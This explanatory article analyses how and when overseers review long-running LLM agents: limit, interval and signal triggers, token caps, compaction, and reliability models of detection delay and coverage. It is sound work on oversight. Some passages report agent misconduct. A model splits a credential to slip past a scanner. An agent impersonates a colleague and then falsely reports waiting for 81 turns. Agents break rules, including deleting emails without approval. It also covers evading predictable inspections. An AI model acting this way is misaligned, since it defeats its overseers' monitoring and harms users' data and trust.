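# When to Review a Long-Running LLM Agent: Limits, Fixed Intervals and What Happens Between Checks

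## What a checkpoint is and how one can be scheduled

A large language model (LLM) agent is a program in which a language model pursues a goal by using tools, such as a command line, web browser or file editor, and decides what to do next after each result. It can work for hundreds of turns while its overseer, a person or a second model, checks on it only occasionally. A checkpoint is a point at which the overseer reviews the agent's work and can correct or stop it. The timing matters because an agent that has gone wrong usually keeps working until somebody notices, and on a long run nobody may ever read much of what it did.

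### The agent loop

A run begins when the model receives an instruction and a list of available tools. The model reasons about what to do and requests a tool call, such as a command that runs a project's tests. The harness, the ordinary software around the model, executes the call and adds the result to the model's next input. This cycle is called a turn (many papers write "step"), and it repeats until the model answers without requesting a tool.

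Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, a guide for developers who build on the company's coding agent, Claude Code, gives an example in which a user asks for a fix to the failing tests in one file. In the first turn, the model runs the tests and gets three failures. In the second, it reads the code and the tests. In the third, it edits the code and reruns the tests, which pass. The fourth turn is a plain-text report. Anthropic counts all four as turns, but only the three with tool calls count toward the optional cap on turns.

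These turns run one after another without returning control to the developer's program. The basic loop doesn't pause for a review, so a developer who wants one has to add it, for example with a "hook", which is code that can change or block a tool call before it runs.

GitHub's *The agent loop* describes the same cycle for Copilot CLI, the company's command-line agent, and adds that the model receives the full conversation on every call, including all earlier tool calls and results. A mistaken decision at one turn therefore becomes part of the input to later turns. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) reports an experiment on this in a simulated stock-trading task. Recent models kept to their assigned goal under pressure, but when given a history in which a weaker agent had already drifted from it, they often continued in the same direction.

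### Reviews and saved states

"Checkpoint" has an older meaning in computing: a copy of a program's state from which the program can restart after a crash. Agent software also uses the word this way. *Agent Checkpointing* describes such a feature in Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's software for testing models. Inspect can save an agent's messages, files and event history every few turns, every few minutes or every so many tokens (the word fragments in which a model reads and writes), with a default of 500,000 tokens. The saves are meant to let a test lasting hours or days resume where it broke off. Nobody judges the agent's conduct when they are made, even though the settings resemble a review schedule.

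"Saved state" is a clearer name for this kind of checkpoint, and a run can have many saved states but few reviews. In *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026), the harness saves the state before every action, but a review happens only when the agent requests one or an interval runs out.

### One run under three schedules

In an invented task of 60 turns, a developer asks an agent to fix a customer report that prints dates one day off, and to leave the shared test database alone because another team is using it. The agent does well for 22 turns. It reads the report code, reproduces the error and traces it to a time-zone conversion. At turn 23 a test fails with an error from the database driver, the library that connects the program to its database. The failure is unrelated to the date problem, but the agent concludes that the driver is outdated and starts replacing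 it. From this point it is pursuing the wrong goal. The installation command fails at turn 27, and the agent repeats it at turns 29 and 31 with the same error. It then finds a workaround and spends the rest of the run repairing everything that the new driver breaks. At turn 60 it reports that it has modernised the database code, but the report's dates are still one day off.

If the overseer reviews only when the agent stops, they find the mistake at turn 60, 37 turns after it began. With a review every 20 turns, they correctly find nothing wrong at turn 20 and catch the mistake at turn 40, after 17 turns. The length of that delay is partly luck, since the same schedule would have caught a mistake made at turn 39 after one turn.

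Suppose the third failure of the same command triggers a review. The overseer then reviews the run at turn 31, eight turns after the mistake. This is the best result of the three, but it depends on the installation failing. If the new driver had installed on the first attempt, the agent would have been just as wrong, and nothing would have triggered a review.

All of this optimistically assumes that the overseer recognises the mistake on reading it. *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) describes a real run with a review every five steps. At step 10 the agent had the faulty code in view, but the reviewing model wrongly concluded that the agent had not located the fault and told it to keep exploring. It advised repairing the code only after step 15, when the agent had already decided to submit its work.

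### Four choices that are easy to confuse

Checkpoint schedules differ in what starts a review. Limit-triggered review happens when the agent stops or reaches a cap on tokens, turns, time or money. Fixed-interval review happens after every *k* turns, whatever the agent is doing. Signal-triggered review happens when a warning sign appears, such as a repeated action or a skipped test, so something must inspect every turn for the sign. LivePlan, built by Liu and colleagues, does this with simple deterministic rules and calls a second language model only when a rule fires.

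An adaptive interval shortens after trouble and lengthens after healthy work. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Cadence*, start with an interval of five turns. They add two turns after each review that finds the agent broadly on track, up to a maximum of 20, and go back to five after a review that finds serious trouble. In the date-fixing run this rule would put reviews at turns 5, 12, 21 and 32, so that the overseer could catch the mistake nine turns after it began. The run also exposes a weakness of the rule, since 22 healthy turns had stretched the interval to 11 just before the agent went wrong. Yu and colleagues let the reviewer set the next interval directly. The reviewer gives an urgency *ρ* between 0 and 1, and the next review comes after

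*L* = *L*<sub>min</sub> + (1 − *ρ*)(*L*<sub>max</sub> − *L*<sub>min</sub>)

turns. With bounds of 5 and 20 turns, chosen here for illustration, an urgency of 0.2 puts the next review 17 turns away and an urgency of 0.8 puts it 8 turns away.

Designers also combine these triggers. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026), an agent reviews its own work at the end of a response only under certain conditions, such as a failed tool, 10 tool calls or five minutes of work.

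How much of the record the overseer reads is a separate choice. In Cadence, the reviewer assesses the turns since the last review. In *Wink* (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a system in use at Meta, the reviewer receives the whole record so far each time. This requires more reading. With reviews at turns 20, 40 and 60, the reviewer would read 120 turns in total for a 60-turn run. But an overseer who looked only at the latest turn of the date-fixing run might see a competent repair to the database code and have no reason to object.

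OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case in which the latest action alone did not provide enough information. A scanner had blocked the company's model from using an access credential. The model split the credential into two disguised fragments and reassembled them at runtime, so the scanner never processed the whole string. OpenAI later introduced a monitor that reads the entire trajectory, which is the full sequence of actions and results.

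The agent pauses during a synchronous review and keeps working during an asynchronous one. An asynchronous review that begins at turn 40 and takes as long as three turns of work therefore delivers its verdict at turn 43. Nanda and colleagues chose asynchronous review to spare developers the delay, and found that the agent had sometimes recovered on its own before the guidance arrived. Wang, Ye and colleagues used a synchronous version of the same design in their experiments, because otherwise the step at which guidance arrived would have varied unpredictably with the speed of the two models.

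Finally, overseers differ in what they may do. The weakest can only advise. Wink, for example, can only insert a reminder into the agent's conversation, and Nanda and colleagues attributed 37% of a sample of runs that did not recover to the agent ignoring that reminder. Other overseers can reject the agent's proposed action and make it choose a replacement, as Cadence does in serious cases. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) draws this line between an advisory review, which can record a rejection but leaves the agent free to proceed, and an effective gate, whose decision changes what can happen next.

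An overseer may also roll the run back to a saved state, but this restores only what the system saved. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Rolling back the agent's own state would leave the account under the wrong name. As a last resort, the overseer can stop the run. *AutoSOTA* (2026), an automated research system, has a monitor that can tell the agent to give up a line of work and ends the run at a time limit. OpenAI's monitor pauses the session and alerts the user, who can let the agent continue if the alarm was false.

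Real systems differ in several of these choices at once, which makes them hard to compare. Wink and Cadence differ in all four, so a difference in their results could not by itself show that one interval is better than the other.

### Drift that wastes work and drift that breaks a rule

Researchers use "drift" for different kinds of departure from an agent's task. In *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike and colleagues (2025) use it to mean a tendency to deviate over time from the goal in the original instructions. Liu and colleagues include any departure from common expectations of a run, such as spending too long looking for the right bug. Nanda and colleagues use "specification drift" to cover both unrequested edits and ignored constraints.

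How early a review needs to happen depends mainly on whether the drift harms only the task or also breaks a constraint. Replacing the database driver wasted time, but the developer can discard the changes and start again from turn 22. Suppose instead that at turn 26 the agent had deleted and rebuilt the shared test database, which the developer had told it to leave alone. The other team's data would be gone. The review at turn 31 would still prevent 29 turns of useless work, but it would come five turns too late to save the data.

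In *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue more generally that a retry can often repair a failed task, while a breach of a safety constraint may be irreversible. They also show that an agent can complete its task and break a constraint in the same run. In their leading example, a user asks an agent to clean up an inbox and to get approval before deleting anything. Many harmless exchanges later, the user asks it to resume, and it deletes emails without asking. The researchers tested GPT-5.5 on matched versions of such tasks. After a long intervening history, the model completed the task but broke the constraint in 12.4% of runs when the constraint appeared only earlier in the conversation, and in 1.0% when the current request repeated it.

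An agent can break a rule because it has forgotten it or because it persists in trying to finish a task. *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished* (2026) describes tasks that an agent cannot complete without breaking a documented rule. When the user stayed silent or agreed, agents broke the rule to finish. When the user asked for the basis of each action, the agents left the task unfinished and reported back.

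*World of Workflows* (2026), a benchmark of office-software tasks, scores the two outcomes separately, with one success rate for reaching the goal and another for reaching it without violating a constraint. Most experiments on review schedules record only whether the agent reached the goal. Wang, Ye and colleagues use collections of real software faults, as do Liu and colleagues, and in the Cadence experiments a run succeeds if the final code passes a set of tests. An agent that fixed the dates but also wiped the shared database could count as a success. These experiments can show which schedule rescues more tasks, but they provide little evidence about which one prevents more breaches.

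When a breach can't be undone, it also matters whether the review comes before or after the action runs. Cadence and LivePlan examine a proposed action before it runs, though Cadence does so only on the turns it has scheduled for review. *AgentTether* (2026) checks every tool result, with its strictest thresholds for destructive actions, but only after the tool has run, so a first destructive command will already have taken effect.

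### Detection delay and coverage

Schedules can be compared by their detection delay and coverage. Detection delay is the number of turns between the start of the drift and the review that catches it. Coverage is the share of the agent's turns that a reviewer reads. A rule that only counts repeated commands does not add to coverage, even if it runs at every turn.

Better coverage can come with a longer delay. An overseer who reads the entire date-fixing record at the end has a coverage of 100% and a delay of 37 turns. One who responds to the third failed installation by reading the last ten turns has a delay of eight turns but has read only a sixth of the run. An overseer who reads the latest five turns at every 20th turn has a coverage of 25%, and could still catch the mistake in the review at turn 40 because the agent is working on the driver at that point. The same schedule would miss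 a database deletion at turn 26 unless some trace of the deletion was still visible ten turns later.

Coverage can be measured from records. Delay is harder to measure because, in a real run, someone has to decide when the drift began. Wang, Wen and colleagues had a language model read failed runs in full and mark the earliest error that led to the failure. For 88 of these runs, human annotators had already marked the decisive mistake, meaning the step whose correction would have avoided the failure. In 37 of the 88, the model marked an earlier step than the annotators did. Both can be correct, because the earliest error and the decisive mistake can be different steps. But in those 37 runs, the delay before any later review is longer if it is counted from the model's step.

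## What stop reasons and token limits tell an overseer

Limit-triggered review is the easiest schedule to set up, because model services and agent frameworks already report when a model stops generating or a run reaches a cap. The developer only has to attach a review to one of those reports. By default, most of these reports go to a program that either ends the run or starts it again.

### Stop reasons from the model services

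A model service returns a stop reason with each response, so an agent run produces at least one per turn. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* lists seven for the Messages API, which programs use to call the company's Claude models.

| Stop reason | What happened | What Anthropic advises next |
|---|---|---|
| `end_turn` | The model finished its response | Use the response |
| `tool_use` | The model requested a tool | Run the tool and return the result |
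| `max_tokens` | The response reached the developer's cap on its length | Raise the cap or continue the response |
| `stop_sequence` | The model wrote a string that the developer had chosen as an end marker | Check which string it was |
| `pause_turn` | Tools that run on Anthropic's servers, such as web search, reached their iteration limit (10 per request by default) | Send the response back so that the model continues |
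| `refusal` | The model declined to respond | Read the details and retry on another model |
| `model_context_window_exceeded` | The response filled the context window | Treat the response as cut off |

None of this advice involves a person reading the agent's earlier work. Even a refusal, which an overseer might want to know about, normally leads to a retry on a different model. For `pause_turn`, Anthropic's sample code automatically sends the unfinished response back, making up to five requests in all. At 10 iterations per request, the model could go through 50 rounds of searching or running code before the function returns.

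In the date-fixing run, the service would return `tool_use` 59 times and `end_turn` once. An overseer who reviewed at every stop reason would review every turn, so in practice a schedule based on stop reasons waits for `end_turn`, which means only that the model ended its response normally. Anthropic warns that this response is sometimes empty, typically after a tool result, which leaves the overseer no report to read. If correcting the message format doesn't help, Anthropic suggests sending a new message that asks the model to continue.

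OpenAI's Responses API gives a reason only when a response is incomplete. *Get a model response* lists four reasons: the response reached its cap on output tokens, it reached a cap on messages, a content filter stopped it, or new input "steered" it. A response is steered when the developer's program sends an instruction while the model is still generating. The server can then automatically start another response with that instruction.

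OpenAI's *Create a model response* explains that the cap on output tokens includes the tokens a model uses for reasoning. In *Responses API* (2026), a draft post for OpenAI's developer forum, a developer reports that some models with a tight cap used all their tokens on reasoning and returned no visible message. An overseer called in by that stop would find nothing readable in the response.

One kind of stop at OpenAI does call for human review. A separate monitor reviews the model's reasoning and actions and can block a conversation over, for example, a possibly unintended deletion or transfer of data. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* instructs developers not to retry the blocked work automatically, and to have the responsible user or operator compare the agent's actions with the intended task. This review is signal-triggered, because the monitor reacts to what the agent did, regardless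 of how many tokens it used. The monitor runs asynchronously, so the deletion may already have happened when it blocks the conversation. It can block only conversations whose context the program preserves in certain ways. For other requests to the Responses API it can send alerts, and it does not cover the Chat Completions API, another OpenAI interface.

In Strands Agents, a framework for building agents, the stop reason `interrupt` means that the run has stopped for human input, while `maxTokens` means that it has reached a token limit.

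### Caps on a whole run

A stop reason describes one response. Developers limit a whole run with caps in the agent framework, and reaching a cap also returns control to a program.

The Claude Agent SDK, Anthropic's toolkit for building on the Claude Code agent loop, has no cap on turns or spending unless the developer sets one. Anthropic considers this fine for well-defined tasks but warns that an open-ended request, such as improving a codebase, can run for a long time. When a run reaches its turn cap, the SDK ends it without a final report and labels the result `error_max_turns`. The result also includes the last response's stop reason, which would normally be `tool_use`. An overseer who watched only the stop reasons would see an ordinary tool request and could miss that the run had hit its cap. The program can resume the session later with its full context.

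A run can also exceed the SDK's caps. The SDK compares spending with the dollar cap only after a response arrives, so a run can overshoot by the cost of that response, plus whatever any subagents (agents that the main one has started) spend before they stop. If the user has queued another message when the run reaches its turn cap, the SDK restarts the turn count from zero for that message but carries over the spending total.

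In OpenAI's Agents SDK, a run that exceeds its turn cap raises an exception, an error that the developer's program has to handle. OpenAI's *Running agents* also shows how to replace the exception with a prepared answer. A user who gets the example answer learns that the agent couldn't finish within the limit and is asked for a narrower request, but learns nothing about what the agent did before it stopped. The SDK can also pause a run for a person to approve a tool call, but that pause depends on the tool, not on the turn cap.

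LangChain's LangGraph framework represents an agent as a graph whose nodes do the work, and it caps the number of "super-steps". According to LangChain's *Graph API overview*, nodes that run in parallel share one super-step, while nodes that run in sequence take one each. In a simple agent with one node for the model and one for its tools, a turn with a tool call takes two super-steps, so the 60-turn date-fixing run would take 119. The same cap therefore allows about half as many turns in this graph as in either SDK.

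A LangGraph run that reaches its step limit ends in an error. LangChain's *GRAPH_RECURSION_LIMIT* advises developers to check their program for an infinite loop or, if the graph is simply complex, to raise the limit, which its example sets to 1,000. Such a check examines the program's logic, but an agent can drift even when that logic is sound. An older guide, LangChain's *How to return state before hitting recursion limit*, describes an approach more useful to an overseer, in which the graph tracks its remaining steps and returns its work before the error occurs.

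Inspect offers the widest choice of limits. UK AISI's *Setting Limits* describes caps on clock time, working time, messages, turns, tokens and cost. When a test reaches a cap, it ends early and Inspect scores whatever output exists, nearly always as incorrect. The type of cap matters for a schedule. A cap of 30 messages, for example, counts the opening instructions and every tool result, so an agent that starts with two messages and uses one tool per turn would reach it after 14 turns. If one agent uses another as a tool and the second agent reaches its cap, Inspect notifies only the first agent's model, and the test continues.

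### Limits that restart the work

A limit can also pause a run only so that the software can resume it. *Supervisor Agent long-running tasks*, from the data-software company Databricks, describes a supervisor agent whose tasks may take longer than a single request allows. In long-running mode, the agent pauses shortly before the request would time out and sends the developer's program a continuation request, which includes the number of tool-call steps completed so far. The program sends back a matching response, and the agent carries on from where it stopped. This repeats until the task is complete.

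Databricks calls this pause a checkpoint, and a developer could hold back the response until someone had reviewed the work. The protocol doesn't require a review, since the response contains only an identifier that matches the request. Databricks's own AI Playground sends the response on the user's behalf and shows one uninterrupted conversation, so a run could pass through many checkpoints without the user knowing it had paused.

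Inspect's turn, time and token triggers save the agent's state without a review, and they fire only at the next turn boundary. UK AISI notes that a 10-minute tool call delays the save until the call returns. A review attached to the same trigger would also have to wait until the tool had finished. Databricks' pause can likewise happen only between steps, so a single long tool call may still time out.

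Adding a real pause takes some care. LangGraph lets a developer interrupt a run for human input, but on resuming, it reruns the interrupted node from the beginning. A node that had sent an email before the interruption would send it again unless the developer had guarded against this. UK AISI's *Changelog* describes a more direct method in version 0.3.287 of Inspect that lets other software hold and rewrite an agent's conversation at a turn boundary.

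### One token limit, several schedules

"Review the agent at the token limit" can mean several different things, because token counts differ in what they include. Suppose that each turn adds 2,000 tokens to the conversation, of which the model writes 500, and the rest are instructions and tool results. The model re-reads all the earlier text at every turn, as agent loops normally require. Turn *n* then involves 2,000*n* tokens, and the total for the first *n* turns is

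2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + *n*) = 1,000*n*(*n* + 1).

A trigger at every million total tokens first fires at turn 32, when *n*(*n* + 1) reaches 1,000 (31 × 32 is 992 and 32 × 33 is 1,056). It fires again at turns 45 and 55. Other token limits give very different schedules for the same run.

| Token limit | What it counts | When it is reached |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 tokens per response | What the model writes in one response | Never |
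| Every million total tokens | Everything the model reads and writes, including text it re-reads | Turns 32, 45, 55, 63, 71 and so on |
| A million weighted tokens | 10% of what the model reads plus all it writes | Turn 98 |
| A 200,000-token context window | The conversation at its current length | Turn 100 |
| A million output tokens | Only what the model writes | Turn 2,000 |

The weighted count uses one of UK AISI's formulas for Inspect, which can also count total or output tokens. The last row applies only if the run can continue after its context window fills.

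If an overseer reviews a run after every million total tokens, the reviews become more frequent as the run goes on. The gap at turn *n* is about 500/*n* turns, so it shrinks from 13 turns after the first review to five by turn 100. Each gap involves roughly the same amount of computation but less and less new work. The extra reviews happen because the model has to re-read a growing history, not because of how the agent behaves.

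This trigger would do fairly well in the date-fixing run. The agent goes wrong at turn 23, and the first review comes nine turns later, at turn 32. But if each turn had added 500 tokens instead of 2,000, the first review would have been due at turn 63, after the run had ended. With this trigger, an agent that reads large files gets reviewed sooner than one that makes short, consequential changes.

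A spending cap gives another schedule. Services often charge much less for text cached since the previous turn. At the sample prices in *Setting Limits* ($2 per million tokens read, $10 per million written, $2.50 per million put in the cache and $0.10 per million read back from it), the run in the table would reach a one-dollar cap at turn 21 without caching and at about turn 63 with it. A change in billing could therefore triple the interval between reviews without any change in the agent's behavior.

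### What compaction changes

Many agents keep running when the context window fills. The Claude Agent SDK, for example, automatically replaces older messages with a summary as the conversation approaches the limit. This compaction appears in the program's message stream as a "compact boundary", but by default it doesn't trigger a review.

Compaction also changes the schedules in the example. Suppose that at turn 100 it reduces the 200,000-token conversation to a 20,000-token summary. The window then has room for another 90 turns and next fills at turn 190. The trigger on total tokens fires much less often at first, because the model has far less to re-read each turn. Just before compaction it was firing every five turns. Ignoring the tokens used to write the summary, it next fires 22 turns later, at turn 122.

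A longer interval is risky at this point because, as Anthropic warns, compaction may lose specific instructions from early in the conversation. If the user's opening message told the agent to leave a shared database alone and the summary omitted this, the agent would continue without the rule and with fewer reviews. Anthropic recommends keeping lasting rules in CLAUDE.md, a project file that the SDK adds to every request. The GPT-5.5 result from Shen and colleagues also supports repeating a constraint in the current request, although they did not test what happens when a summary drops it.

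For the same reason, compaction might be a good time for a review. A developer can attach code that runs just before it, and Anthropic suggests using this to archive the full transcript. The same code could call an overseer while the original instructions and the complete history are still in the agent's context. The overseer could check the work so far and, once compaction has produced a summary, compare that summary with the instructions. Without the archive, a later reviewer who saw only the agent's current context could hardly tell what the summary had left out.

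The documentation offers no evidence on how well such reviews work, and they would often come late. At 2,000 tokens per turn, the 60-turn date-fixing run would reach only 120,000 tokens, so it would finish without compacting.

### The case for and against reviewing at a limit

Waiting until the agent stops has the advantage of not interrupting its work. A review during a run either delays the agent, which can use up its time for the task, or produces a late verdict. In Inspect, the wait for an approver doesn't count as working time but does count toward the overall time limit, and UK AISI warns that a slow approver can use up a test's limit.

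A finished run is also easier to judge. The overseer of a coding agent can read the final report, run the tests and compare the whole change with the request. Halfway through, a failing test may mean only that the agent hasn't reached that part of the job. The experiments on finished work, discussed later, address how much this helps reviewers. The advantage applies only when the agent stops on its own, because a cap can end a run in the middle of an edit. If a cap had stopped the date-fixing agent at turn 30, the developer would have received a half-installed database driver and no report.

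Caps work even when nobody notices a problem. UK AISI recommends them for agents that get stuck on a task they have no realistic prospect of finishing. An agent that repeats a failing command forever never returns `end_turn`, so a reviewer who waited for it to finish would never review it. A turn cap ends that run. If somebody then reads the record before the program resumes, the cap also limits how many turns can pass without a review.

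All these triggers measure resource use, so they can miss an agent that drifts while staying within its limits. With a cap of 100 turns, the date-fixing agent would finish at turn 60 and the service would return `end_turn`. The Claude Agent SDK would record the run as a success because the agent produced a final answer and reached no limit. The report's dates would still be wrong, and a program that called the overseer only when a run hit its cap would send the report to the user without review.

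Lowering the cap to 40 turns would alert the overseer 17 turns after the mistake. It would also stop every healthy task that needed more than 40 turns, and the overseer would have to separate those from the tasks that had gone wrong. LangChain acknowledges that complex graphs may reach the default limit in normal operation. Length isn't a reliable warning sign either, since most of the long runs in one deployment described later were successful.

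No cap helps much against a destructive action, because such an action can use very few resources. Deleting the shared test database at turn 26 would take one short command and might use fewer tokens than reading a source file. To catch it with a resource limit, the overseer would have to set the limit so low that the agent reached it on almost every turn, and the review would still have to happen before the command ran.

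## Models of how much goes unexamined between reviews

The detection delays in the date-fixing run depended on where the mistake fell. Averaging over all the turns at which it could have happened gives a fairer comparison of schedules. Reliability engineers developed most of the mathematics for this before language models existed, for equipment that can fail unnoticed. Nakagawa's *Inspection Policies*, a chapter of the textbook *Maintenance Theory of Reliability*, gives the examples of standby generators and stored missiles, whose failures are found only when somebody checks them. The formulas rely on several assumptions that do not hold for agents.

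### The average delay under a fixed interval

Suppose the overseer reviews every *k* turns and always recognises drift. If drift is equally likely to start at any turn and continues until a review catches it, the wait for the next review is equally likely to be anything from zero to *k* turns, and averages *k*/2. Nakagawa derives the same average for failed equipment.

Now suppose that each review catches existing drift only with probability *p*, whatever happened at earlier reviews. It then takes 1/*p* reviews on average to catch it. The first comes after *k*/2 turns on average, and each of the remaining 1/*p* − 1 takes another *k* turns. The mean delay is

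*k*/2 + *k*(1/*p* − 1) = *k*(1/*p* − 1/2).

With a review every 20 turns, this gives 10 turns if the overseer catches everything and 30 turns if they catch half. To get back to 10 turns, the less reliable overseer would have to review about every seven turns. (Counting in whole turns, as in the date-fixing run, takes half a turn off each of these delays.)

The assumption that reviews are independent is doubtful, because a reviewing model that misreads a run once may misread it again for the same reason. Suppose that it catches half of all drifts with probability 0.9 per review and the other half with probability 0.1. Its average catch rate is 0.5, which would give a mean delay of 30 turns if every drift were equally easy to catch. The mean delay is instead 101 turns, because the easy cases take 12 turns on average and the hard ones take 190.

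The formula also assumes that the run continues until somebody catches the drift. In a 60-turn run with reviews at turns 20, 40 and 60, drift that starts in the first third can be caught at any of three reviews, while drift that starts in the last third can be caught only at turn 60. At *p* = 0.5, the chances of escaping every review are 12.5%, 25% and 50% for the three thirds, or 29% on average. The average delay leaves out these cases because the drift is never caught.

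### Irregular gaps

Limit-triggered reviews rarely come at even intervals. Let *X* be the length of a gap between reviews, and assume for now that the gaps have nothing to do with the drift and that every review catches it. A long gap contains more turns than a short one, so drift is more likely to start in it. The chance that drift starts in a gap of a given length is proportional to that length times how often such gaps occur. Once it has started there, the average wait is half the gap. Multiplying the two and adding up over all gaps gives

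mean delay = E[*X*²] / (2E[*X*]),

where E means the average.

If gaps of 10 and 90 turns are equally common, the mean gap is 50 turns and the mean delay is 41. A steady interval of 50 turns has a mean delay of only 25 for the same number of reviews. The uneven schedule has a longer delay because 90% of turns fall in the long gaps, where the mean delay is 45 turns, and only 10% fall in the short ones, where it is 5.

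The token trigger described earlier shows the effect on a smaller scale. Its reviews at turns 32, 45, 55, 63 and 71 give a mean delay of 10 turns, while five evenly spaced reviews would have given about seven.

### When drift changes the timing of a limit

Uneven gaps can be an advantage if drift makes the next review come sooner. Suppose that a review happens whenever the agent has written a certain number of tokens, which takes *k* turns of healthy work. A drifting agent writes *r* times as many tokens per turn. On average, half the allowance remains when the drift begins, so it lasts for another

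*k*/(2*r*) turns.

With *k* = 20, an agent that writes four times as much after going wrong reaches the limit after 2.5 turns on average. One that writes half as much takes 20 turns on average, compared with 10 under a fixed interval of 20 turns. The limit does better than the fixed interval when *r* is above 1 and worse when *r* is below 1.

An agent can end up writing more or less. The date-fixing agent would probably write more after turn 23, because it has to repair everything that the new driver breaks. The agent that spent 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply would probably write less.

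The same applies to reviews that happen only when the agent stops. Suppose an agent that hasn't drifted has a 1 in 50 chance of stopping at each turn. If drift makes it give up easily and raises the chance to 1 in 5, the review comes after about five turns. If drift keeps it busy and lowers the chance to 1 in 500, the review comes after about 500 turns.

### Reviewing when a measurement crosses a line

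Control engineers have studied a version of signal-triggered review in which a controller acts only when a measurement passes a set limit. Åström and Bernhardsson (1999), in *Comparison of Periodic and Event Based Sampling for First-Order Stochastic Systems*, compared this with measuring at regular times. Their simplest case is a quantity that should stay at zero but wanders under random disturbances. One controller measures and corrects the quantity at fixed intervals of *h*. The other resets it to zero as soon as it reaches a distance *d* from zero. Reaching that distance takes an average time of *d*² in their units, so the two controllers act equally often on average when *h* = *d*².

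At equal rates, the variance (the average squared distance from zero) was 3 + √3, or about 4.7, times as large under the fixed schedule as under the second controller. Part of the difference came from the second controller's more powerful correction, which could reset the quantity at once. When the fixed schedule could do the same, its variance was *h*/2, compared with *d*²/6 for the second controller, which is still three times as large. A fixed schedule makes many of its corrections when the quantity is already close to zero, and corrects some large deviations late.

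Åström and Bernhardsson also found that the advantage grows when measurements are far apart and the system is unstable, meaning that a deviation tends to increase by itself. The same may be true of agents, because an agent's mistakes become part of its later input. But this is an analogy, since the proof concerns one number that follows a known equation.

The comparison also counts only corrections and ignores the work of constant watching. Their formula for a less attentive controller gives a variance about 45% higher when the device checks the quantity only ten times in the average interval between corrections. Checking every turn of an agent's run with simple rules costs little, but having a second model read every turn may cost as much as the reviews it is meant to save.

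A bigger difference is that nobody can measure an agent's distance from its goal directly. A repeated command or skipped test is only a sign that something may be wrong, and some drift produces no sign at all. Suppose that 60% of drifts set off a warning after four turns on average and the others never do. With a perfect overseer who responds to every warning and also reviews every 20 turns, the mean delay is at most

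0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 10 = 6.4 turns.

The delay can be shorter because a scheduled review sometimes comes before the warning. Without scheduled reviews, drifts that the rules can detect would still be caught after about four turns, but the other 40% would go unnoticed until the run ended.

### Late and never seen

Delay is a useful measure only if a later review can still find the drift. Suppose that an overseer inspects the current state of a project and doesn't read the record of how it got there. If the agent switches off the tests for five turns and then restores them, the overseer can notice only during those five turns. In general, a deviation that stays visible for *L* turns, where *L* is less than *k*, coincides with a review with probability *L*/*k*. The overseer misses it with probability

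1 − *L*/*k*.

If *L* is five turns and reviews happen every 20, the chance that they miss the event is 75%. *L* is how long the evidence lasts. Deleting a database table takes one turn, but an overseer can discover the loss for as long as the table is missing.

Reading part of the record helps. An overseer who reads the last *w* turns at each review has a coverage of *w*/*k*. They see at least part of an *L*-turn deviation with probability

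(*L* + *w* − 1)/*k*,

up to a maximum of 1, because the review can now come during the deviation or shortly afterwards. Reading five turns at every 20th turn raises the chance of seeing the disabled tests from 25% to 45%. For an action that takes one turn and leaves no trace outside the record, the chance is 25%, the same as the coverage. All these figures are chances of seeing the evidence, and the overseer still has to recognise it.

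An overseer can reach the same coverage with a few long readings or many short ones. Short, frequent readings reduce the wait for the next review but may give the overseer too little context to recognise drift. The table applies the formula for mean delay to three ways of reading a quarter of the run. The catch rates are invented for illustration.

| Turns read | Assumed chance of catching drift per review | Mean delay |
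|---|---|---|
| 5 of every 20 | 0.3 | 57 turns |
| 10 of every 40 | 0.7 | 37 turns |
| 20 of every 80 | 0.9 | 49 turns |

With these numbers, the middle schedule is best. Different catch rates would change which schedule is best, so an overseer can't choose an interval sensibly without knowing how much context the reviewer needs.

Sending the reviewer the whole record so far at each review, as Wink does, makes the reading grow quickly. A run of *N* turns, where *N* is a multiple of *k*, requires

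*k* + 2*k* + … + *N* = *N*(*N* + *k*)/(2*k*)

turns of reading. For a 600-turn run with a review every 20 turns, that is 9,300 turns, more than 15 times the length of the run.

A fixed schedule can also leave the end of a run unexamined. If a run stops at turn 59 and the overseer reviews only at multiples of 20, no one reviews the last 19 turns, almost a third of the work. A final review when the agent stops covers those turns, so it makes sense to use both triggers.

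### Predictable and random timing

The models so far assume that the agent behaves the same way whether or not a review is coming. Viscolani (1992), in *Random inspection schedules with non-decreasing intensity*, considers a subject who wants to avoid detection, such as a taxpayer who knows the inspection dates and resumes paying just before each one. Some offences, such as failing to issue a till receipt, leave no trace for an inspector who arrives later. Viscolani argues that fixed schedules are not useful against such a person and that inspections have to come at random times.

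Random timing increases the delay. Viscolani shows that if a review is equally likely at any moment, however long ago the last one was, the mean delay equals the average gap between reviews. A fixed schedule has half that delay. The formula for irregular gaps gives the same result, because this kind of random timing produces many short gaps and a few very long ones. If the overseer catches drift with probability *p* at each review, the mean delay is *k*/*p* for random reviews and *k*(1/*p* − 1/2) for fixed ones, so random timing adds half an interval whatever the value of *p*.

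*Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz, 2020) works out when that drawback is worth accepting. In its model, a regulator makes costly inspections of a firm whose quality rises and falls, partly according to effort that the regulator can't see. The firm cares about its reputation, which depends on the results. Among the policies that keep the firm working hard, the best one depends on what the regulator needs. If it mainly wants information about quality, it should inspect at fixed times. If it mainly wants to maintain effort, it should inspect at random, with a constant probability per unit of time. If both matter, the best policy can combine the two. The regulator waits for a known period after each inspection, then inspects with some probability. If it doesn't inspect then, it inspects at random from that point on.

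A known quiet period works in this model, even though it seems to invite the firm to relax. Quality is persistent, so neglect during that period can still show at the next inspection. A known quiet period would be a poor choice for Viscolani's missing receipts.

The next table compares schedules that average 20 turns between reviews. It assumes that the overseer sees only the current state and recognises any deviation. The mixed schedule is a simplified version with 10 turns without review, followed by randomly timed reviews.

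| Schedule | Mean delay for lasting drift | Chance of catching a deviation visible for 5 turns | Chance of catching one visible for 20 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
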